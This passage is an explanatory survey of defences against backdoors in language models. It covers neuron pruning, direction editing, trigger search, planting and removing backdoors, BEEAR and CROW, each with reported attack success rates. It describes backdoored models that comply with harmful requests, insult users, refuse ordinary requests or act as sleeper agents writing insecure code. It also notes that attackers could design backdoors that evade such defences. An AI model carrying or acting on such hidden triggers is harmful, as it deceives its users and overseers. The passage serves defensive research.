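Pruning can stop a backdoor while leaving most of the neurons that can produce it in place. Yu, Fu and colleagues found a circuit in Llama-3.1 that can produce the refusal backdoor on its own. It contains about 1.7% of the model's neurons, and its overlap with the cleaned model is also 1.70%. Almost every neuron in the circuit therefore remains in the model that answers normally, and the 0.42% of neurons removed to stop the backdoor must lie mostly outside the circuit. These figures are evidence against the paper's conclusion that backdoors occupy small circuits separate from ordinary abilities.

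If individual neurons serve both the backdoor and other functions, a defender can try to remove a direction in activation space instead. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) do this for known triggers. They estimate a backdoor direction $b$ from the difference between average activations on triggered and ordinary responses. They then edit the matrices that attention and MLP layers use to write to the residual stream, so that these layers can no longer write along $b$.

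Removing this direction also weakened the model's refusals. In Gemma-3-4B with a backdoor that insults the user, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by 14.01 percentage points. Kim and colleagues therefore estimate four directions linked to refusal, put them in a matrix $R$, and edit each output matrix $W$ as follows:

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}, \qquad u = (I-RR^\top)\,b$$

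The vector $u$ is the part of the backdoor direction perpendicular to refusal. Subtracting along $u$ makes $b^\top W'$ zero, so the layer no longer writes along the backdoor direction, and leaves $R^\top W'$ equal to $R^\top W$. Edits to earlier layers can still disturb refusal, so the method applies a further correction at each layer. With both steps, the share of harmful requests answered rose by only 5.83 percentage points.

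Across six backdoors, the full method lowered the mean attack success rate (ASR) from 99.50% to 1.67% in Gemma-3-4B and from 99.08% to 5.00% in Qwen3-4B. Scores on tests of ability fell by less than 1% on average. The method did worst on backdoors that make the model refuse ordinary requests, where it must remove one kind of refusal while preserving another. It left an ASR of up to 15.50% on these backdoors.

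Some backdoors may be outside the parts of the model that a defence edits. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested two removal methods, including a pruning method called Antidote, on EmbedX, a backdoor in the table of input vectors. Neither reliably removed it, because both are based on the assumption that the backdoor is in adapter weights or in the model's later matrices. A defender who prunes only MLP neurons makes a similar assumption.

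## Can training remove a backdoor whose trigger is unknown?

Training can remove some backdoors when the defender doesn't know the trigger, but it has worked best when the defender knew what the backdoor does. The most successful methods for editing individual units need inputs that contain the trigger, which someone who downloads a suspicious model doesn't have.

Retraining may remove a backdoor even if the defender doesn't know its trigger. The defender can plant a second backdoor and train the model to ignore its trigger, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor. Or the defender can disturb the model's activations in the way a trigger might, and train the model to behave normally anyway.

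### Can a defender find the trigger first?

*ToxScreen* is a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It assumes a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean version of the model and cannot be sure that a backdoor exists. The backdoors make models comply with harmful requests, write negatively, label harmful prompts as safe, or disparage one famous person.

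Hughes, Xing and colleagues, who built the benchmark, argue that a defender has to know the unwanted behaviour in advance. Models follow many harmless rules that are much like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish after "Respond Spanish:", so a search for any phrase that changes the output would mostly find harmless ones.

The simplest search tests candidate triggers one at a time. The researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate (ASR). The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. A defender could run this search for a one-token trigger by trying the whole vocabulary. The result is much less useful for longer triggers, because the researchers put the real phrase on the list themselves. They also tested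 every candidate at the position the attacker had used.

Gradient-based searches found strings that jailbreak the model but never found the planted trigger. This makes it more likely that some of DeCNIP's substitute triggers were ordinary jailbreaks too.

A high ASR is weak evidence of a trigger here, because many of the backdoored models had become easy to jailbreak. In Llama-3.1-8B with a backdoor against refusals, the median wrong candidate succeeded on 53% of prompts. In Qwen3-4B with a backdoor in its safety labels, 97% of random candidates flipped the label. To tell triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how strongly changes to the input can alter the refusal signal's dependence on the model's last layers. They call this $\sigma_1$, and compare its value with and without a candidate $c$:

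$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

Most planted triggers pushed this ratio below 0.80, while most jailbreak-like tokens did not. Hughes and colleagues report that combining this score with the refusal signal recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for gradient search.

Some backdoors have no single trigger phrase to find. One model learned its trigger from several phrases for Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor, with an attack success rate (ASR) of up to 97%. The backdoor against a famous person activates whenever the text is about that person.

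### Removing one backdoor can suppress others

If a defender can't find the trigger, removing a different backdoor may still help. Bouger and colleagues tested this in six models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, and Gaperon 1B and 8B. They used eight backdoors in four classes, each with a trigger of three uncommon words:

| Class | Target behaviours |
|---|---|
| Language | Continue in French; continue in German |
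| Sentiment | Describe something positive; describe something negative |
| Fixed sentence | "MY NAME IS BOB"; "MY NAME IS ALICE" |
| Letter case | Write in capitals; write in lower case |

The Gaperon models already had the two language backdoors, so the 50 steps of further pretraining added only the other six.

Removing a backdoor took 20 more training steps. In 1% of the samples, its trigger appeared in the middle of a text, and the text continued as if the trigger weren't there. At a batch size of 1,024, this gave the model about 205 examples of ignoring the trigger. A control run used the same kind of text without triggers, to check whether the backdoors faded by themselves. After each run, the researchers tested all the backdoors on 1,000 new passages.

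In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or the letter-case ones also suppressed the French one, while removing the "BOB" backdoor left it nearly unchanged. The control run had no such effect, so the suppression wasn't just a result of training on more clean text. In most cases where removing one backdoor suppressed another, the reverse was also true.

The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, they still worked almost every time after the researchers removed backdoors from other classes, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that these backdoors use a broader or more robust mechanism. The model may also have learned them more thoroughly, since every poisoned example ended in the same words.

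The Gaperon results are the most relevant to a real attack, because its language backdoors date from pretraining. Removing either one removed the other, so about 205 examples with the German trigger were enough to disable a French trigger that the model had learned from 25,600 poisoned samples. Removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had planted later, also weakened both language backdoors. A defender with a downloaded model would do something similar, planting a new backdoor and then removing it. In the Llama and Qwen experiments, the researchers planted all eight backdoors together, which a defender can't arrange.

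All eight triggers consist of three odd words, so the model may partly have learned to ignore odd words in general. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-sentence backdoors mostly survived even though their triggers have the same form. When the researchers replaced the positive-sentiment trigger with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. They tested only this pair, and say that other pairs might have shown more transfer.

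Training with a higher learning rate or a larger share of triggered samples suppressed more of the other backdoors. Whether removing one backdoor also removes others therefore depends partly on these training settings, as well as on the backdoors.

### Does similarity explain the transfer?

Bouger and colleagues think that removing one backdoor suppresses another if both removals change the model in similar ways. To test this, they invented the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD).

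They first measure how much a removal $i$ changes each attention head and MLP layer $\ell$. They run the model on a set of inputs $D$ before and after the removal, and average the difference between the two activations at the last position:

$$\bar d_i^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\delta\big(h_0^{(\ell)}(x),\,h_i^{(\ell)}(x)\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is usually the cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 2 for opposite ones. The list of these averages is the removal's shift profile. CASD adds up the differences between two profiles:

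$$\text{CASD}_{i,j} = \sum_\ell \big|\bar d_i^{(\ell)} - \bar d_j^{(\ell)}\big|$$

Suppose a model had only three parts. Removing one backdoor shifts them by (0.5, 0.1, 0.3), and removing another shifts them by (0.4, 0.2, 0.3). The shifts differ by 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which add up to a distance of 0.2.

To study the French backdoor, the researchers used English passages followed by the French trigger. At each training step, they measured how close the profile of every other removal came to that of the French backdoor's own removal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the removals that suppressed the French backdoor ended at a distance below 300. A distance of 300 would be an average difference of about 0.28 for each of the model's 1,024 heads and 32 MLP layers.

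The distance and the remaining ASR tended to rise and fall together. Their rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities have the same order, was between 0.875 and 0.945 in the Llama and Qwen models and about 0.7 in the two Gaperon models. The choice of $\delta$ can change the correlation, which fell from 0.904 to 0.725 in Qwen3 8B with ordinary straight-line distance.

This doesn't show that similarity causes the transfer, because a short distance could instead be a result of successful removal. The inputs all contain the French trigger, so the reference profile includes whatever changes at the last position when the model stops preparing to write French. Any training that stops the switch to French will probably change those activations in much the same way. Every run also starts with a working backdoor and no shift, which helps to produce a correlation.

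The timing weakly supports the causal explanation. The ASR stays high while the distance shrinks, then drops sharply once the distance passes a threshold, so the internal change seems to come first. But the ASR measures only whether the output is French, and the model's preference for French could have been weakening from the start without yet changing the output. Tracking the logit difference between French and English words would show whether it had.

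CASD also ignores direction, so two removals that push a head's activation by the same amount in different directions could have a distance of zero. The researchers call CASD a proxy.

Iwahana and colleagues used a measure that avoids some of these problems. For each of two triggers, they computed the average change in a model's activations when the trigger was added to a prompt. They then compared the directions of these changes before removing either backdoor. For jailbreak backdoors with the same kind of trigger, the cosine similarity reached 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For different kinds, such as an inserted word and a writing style, it was 0.6 to 0.8.

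Both triggers make the model comply with harmful requests, so similar answers could again explain the similar activations. To check this, the researchers looked for prompts on which the two triggers led to clearly different answers. They found only 4 out of 99, and the activations were still similar on those 4. On 16 other prompts, they added a string from an ordinary jailbreak search that led to nearly the same answer as the triggers. The two triggers' effects on the activations were more similar to each other than to this string's effect.

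That is modest evidence that the two backdoors share something beyond their output. But the model learned both in the same training run, and the researchers report these similarities only for pairs of jailbreak backdoors. They don't show whether similarity is lower for pairs where removing one backdoor doesn't remove the other.

### Planting backdoors in order to remove them

*Backdoor Collapse* turns this kind of transfer into a defence called Locphylax, which works in two stages:

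1. The defender fine-tunes the suspect model on two new triggers, for example "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi", that both lead to the reply "What can I say".
2. The defender fine-tunes the model again, this time pairing the same triggers with correct answers.

During the first stage, an extra loss pulls the last-layer activations $h$ for the two triggers together. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average activations for each trigger, the loss is

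$$L_{cluster} = \sum_{k=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{k}\lVert h-\mu_k\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{1}\lVert h-\mu_2\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{2}\lVert h-\mu_1\rVert^2$$

where $\mathbb{E}_k$ averages over inputs that contain trigger $k$.

The model's activations for the attacker's trigger cluster with those for the planted triggers, even though the defender never uses the attacker's trigger. In one test, the trigger "Current year: 2024" made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct put "Aha" before its answers. After the first stage, inputs with this trigger appeared next to inputs with the planted triggers in a plot of last-layer activations. The middle layers showed no such consistent pattern.

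According to the paper, the planted reply overwrites the attacker's, so the unknown trigger also starts to produce "What can I say". If so, the clustering is unsurprising, because the last layer's activation determines the next word, and inputs that lead to the same reply should have similar activations there. The more interesting result is that the unknown trigger produces the new reply at all. The model may have learned to give this reply after any out-of-place phrase. Testing it on phrases that were never triggers would show whether it has.

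In the paper's own tests, the defence reduced the average ASR of backdoors planted by fine-tuning from 95–99% to 5.88% in Mistral-7B, 2.92% in Llama-3-8B and 4.42% in Qwen2.5-7B, with almost no change in clean accuracy. Fine-tuning on clean data alone left the average ASR at 41%, 90% and 90%, respectively. A trigger based on sentence structure was harder to remove, and its ASR was still 23.07% after the defence.

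The researchers also looked for the attention heads involved. In the layers that mattered most to each trigger in Qwen2.5-7B, they forced one head at a time to attend equally to all the tokens it could see. The table shows how far this lowered the ASR (in %):

| Trigger | Smallest fall | Average fall | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First planted trigger | 38.2 | 53.59 | 60.2 |
| Second planted trigger | 38.8 | 47.76 | 51.4 |
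| Attacker's trigger, before planting | 39.8 | 40.19 | 43.2 |
| Attacker's trigger, after planting | 72.4 | 93.59 | 99.2 |

After planting, the most important layer for the attacker's trigger changed from layer 18 to layer 4, which was also the most important layer for the planted triggers. The paper concludes that the backdoors now share a pathway.

These falls are surprisingly large. When Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked head from the same base model, the ASR fell by at most about 5%. If disabling almost any head in a layer stops the backdoor, the ablation may be damaging the model more generally. The paper doesn't report clean accuracy for the ablated models. It is also unclear which reply counts as a success after planting. If it is "What can I say", the ablations show where the new reply comes from, and the attacker's old pathway could remain in the model, unused.

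Iwahana and colleagues tested a simpler version of the same idea. They used 200 examples to plant a second backdoor, a jailbreak with the trigger "BadMagic", in an already backdoored model. They then trained the model to refuse harmful requests that contained "BadMagic", which also removed most of the unknown jailbreak backdoor. The method worked in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and in Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters when they planted both backdoors in the same training run.

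More frequent refusals can't explain all of their results. In another test, the unknown trigger made Llama-3.1-8B give wrong answers to school mathematics problems. The model's accuracy on problems containing the trigger rose from 2.0% to 70.5% after the researchers planted and then removed their own wrong-answer backdoor.

The method did much worse when the two backdoors had different purposes. The researchers planted a backdoor that makes the model begin its response with an insult, removed it, and then tested whether an unknown jailbreak backdoor still worked. The jailbreak's attack success rate fell from 79.80% to 61.62% in Llama and from 82.83% to 48.48% in Qwen, but rose slightly in Mistral.

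This seems to contradict *Backdoor Collapse*, where the defence worked even though the planted reply had nothing to do with the attacker's aim. The difference may be due to timing. Locphylax plants its backdoors in a model that already has the attacker's, so the new reply can overwrite the old one, whereas in this test Iwahana and colleagues taught the model both backdoors at once. The prompts may also matter, because their insult backdoor used harmless requests and the jailbreak used harmful ones, so the removal training never covered harmful requests. Until someone tests these explanations separately, a defender shouldn't count on a planted backdoor removing one with a different purpose.

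### Training on simulated disturbances

Two other defences don't plant a backdoor. They disturb the model's activations and train it to behave normally despite the disturbance.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) based *BEEAR* on the observation that a trigger shifts a model's activations in roughly the same direction on every prompt. They saw this at layer 9 of several backdoored models with quite different triggers. A defender could therefore look for the shift without finding the trigger.

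BEEAR alternates between two steps. The first finds a single vector $\delta$ which, when added to the last few positions at one layer, makes the model start to comply with many different harmful requests $x_i$:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{bad}\big) - L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\,y_i^{safe}\big)\Big]$$

Here $F_\theta(x_i,\delta)$ is the model's output with the vector added, $y_i^{safe}$ is a refusal, and $y_i^{bad}$ can be as short as the word "Sure". The second step trains the model to refuse even when $\delta^*$ is added, and also trains it on ordinary examples to preserve its other abilities.

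In the original tests, BEEAR lowered the attack success rate from over 95% to under 1% for backdoors that attackers planted through human feedback, and from 47% to 0% for a sleeper agent that writes insecure code.

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, used a different clue. In a clean model, a token's activation changes only a little from one layer to the next, but they found that triggers cause abrupt jumps. They measured this inconsistency by averaging over layers $l$ and positions $t$:

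$$L_{cons} = \text{average of } 1-\cos\big(H_t^{(l)},\,H_t^{(l-1)}\big)$$

CROW changes the input vectors slightly in the direction that increases this value most, as a stand-in for a trigger. It then trains the model to keep its layers consistent anyway, while still predicting text well:

$$L_{total} = L_{LM} + \alpha\,L_{cons}^{adv}$$

$L_{LM}$ is the usual loss for text prediction, $L_{cons}^{adv}$ is the inconsistency after the disturbance, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that inconsistency. CROW uses 100 clean examples and takes under four minutes on one GPU. In Llama-2-7B, it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of a sentiment backdoor from 65% to 0.53%.

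A refusal backdoor in the same model still worked on 19.63% of prompts, and Min and colleagues had to raise $\alpha$ to bring that below 3%. A defender without the trigger couldn't have measured that success rate, so wouldn't have known that $\alpha$ was too low.

Iwahana and colleagues tested both methods on jailbreak backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, along with their own. Each cell gives the ASR (in %), followed by the MT-Bench score (out of 10):

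| Defence | Random-string trigger | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84 / 5.30 | 92.93 / 5.21 | 77.78 / 5.04 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.58 / 5.40 | 87.88 / 5.44 | 24.24 / 5.32 |
| CROW | 75.76 / 5.16 | 90.91 / 5.31 | 76.77 / 4.89 |
| BEEAR | 8.08 / 1.59 | 58.59 / 4.74 | 16.16 / 4.56 |
| Planted backdoor | 1.01 / 5.44 | 7.07 / 5.42 | 2.02 / 5.19 |

CROW barely helped. BEEAR stopped most attacks that used the random string, but the resulting model could hardly hold a conversation. BEEAR also missed more than half of the attacks that used the style trigger.

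The researchers who tested these methods had a competing method of their own, and they used one run per setting and 99 prompts. They mostly kept default settings, and CROW's original results for Llama-2-7B covered sentiment and refusal, not jailbreaks. Performance at default settings still matters, because a defender can't tune a method to an unknown backdoor.

BEEAR may also share a weakness with the trigger searches in *ToxScreen*. Many different vectors can probably make a model comply with harmful requests, and the one that BEEAR finds may not resemble the trigger's effect. Hughes and colleagues report that a backdoor that suppresses refusals seems unrelated to the model's ordinary refusal direction. Training a model to resist the wrong vector would make it safer in general but leave the backdoor in place.

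### Retraining compared with editing

Retraining needs less knowledge of the trigger than editing does, but most methods need something else instead:

| Method | What the defender needs |
|---|---|
| Editing out a direction (Kim and colleagues) | The trigger and the behaviour it causes |
| Planting a similar backdoor (Iwahana and colleagues) | The kind of behaviour, with examples of it |
| BEEAR | Examples of safe and unwanted replies |
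| Locphylax | Clean data from the training set |
| CROW | 100 clean examples |

CROW requires the least from the defender but did worst in the comparison above. Requiring defenders to know the backdoor's behaviour is realistic for jailbreaks, which every provider worries about, but much less so for a bias towards one company or person. Iwahana and colleagues suggest that a defender could plant several backdoors with different purposes, but warn that this would take more computing and might harm the model.

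An edit can be very small, although even DeCNIP's few neurons included some that the models needed for programming. Retraining can change every weight. Bouger and colleagues report that their training hardly affected general ability, which is true of the removal stage but not of the planting stage in the Qwen3 models. Planting lowered Qwen3 8B's score on the knowledge test MMLU from 74.7 to 70.0, and the removals left it between 69.5 and 69.8. Planting also lowered Qwen3 1.7B's score from 60.3 to 54.0, while Gaperon 8B's score rose. The researchers attribute the drops to the further pretraining, not to the backdoors, but a defender who used their recipe would see the same drops.

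Those tests are also in English. Gaperon processes ordinary French and German with some of the same attention heads that its triggers use, so the removals might have weakened its French and German without lowering any of the reported scores.

The hardest part is checking that the backdoor is gone. Every ASR in this section was measured by researchers who knew the trigger. A defender who plants a backdoor and then removes it can confirm that its trigger no longer works, but that is not evidence about the attacker's trigger. The defender could instead plant several backdoors, train the model to remove only some of them, and test the rest. If the rest stop working too, similar backdoors have probably also been removed. The results for fixed-sentence triggers are a reason to include some among the planted backdoors.

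Attackers could also prepare for this by designing a backdoor whose internal effects don't resemble those of one that defenders are likely to plant, as Iwahana and colleagues and Bouger and colleagues both point out. Neither study tested such an attack.

An ASR of zero, even when measured with the real trigger, doesn't show whether training removed the backdoor or only suppressed it. Bouger and colleagues train the model to ignore a trigger, but the model could still recognise it. Hubinger and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes made a sleeper agent recognise its trigger more precisely. To test whether a backdoor remains, researchers could retrain both the cleaned model and a model that never had the backdoor on a few poisoned examples. If the cleaned model learns the behaviour much faster, part of the backdoor was still there. Bouger and colleagues, Iwahana and colleagues,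 and *Backdoor Collapse* do not report this test.

Editing allows a more direct check, because the researcher knows which units carried the signal and can restore that signal by hand. If the behaviour returns, the later parts of the backdoor still work. For Gaperon, this would prove little, because a model that can write French must keep the parts that produce it. A defender can hope to remove only the link between the trigger and French in this model.

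Retraining and editing can also be combined, because defenders know the trigger of a backdoor they plant themselves. Iwahana and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Li and Kim that plants several backdoors, looks for MLP channels whose weights change in the same way each time, and suppresses those channels to remove an unknown backdoor.
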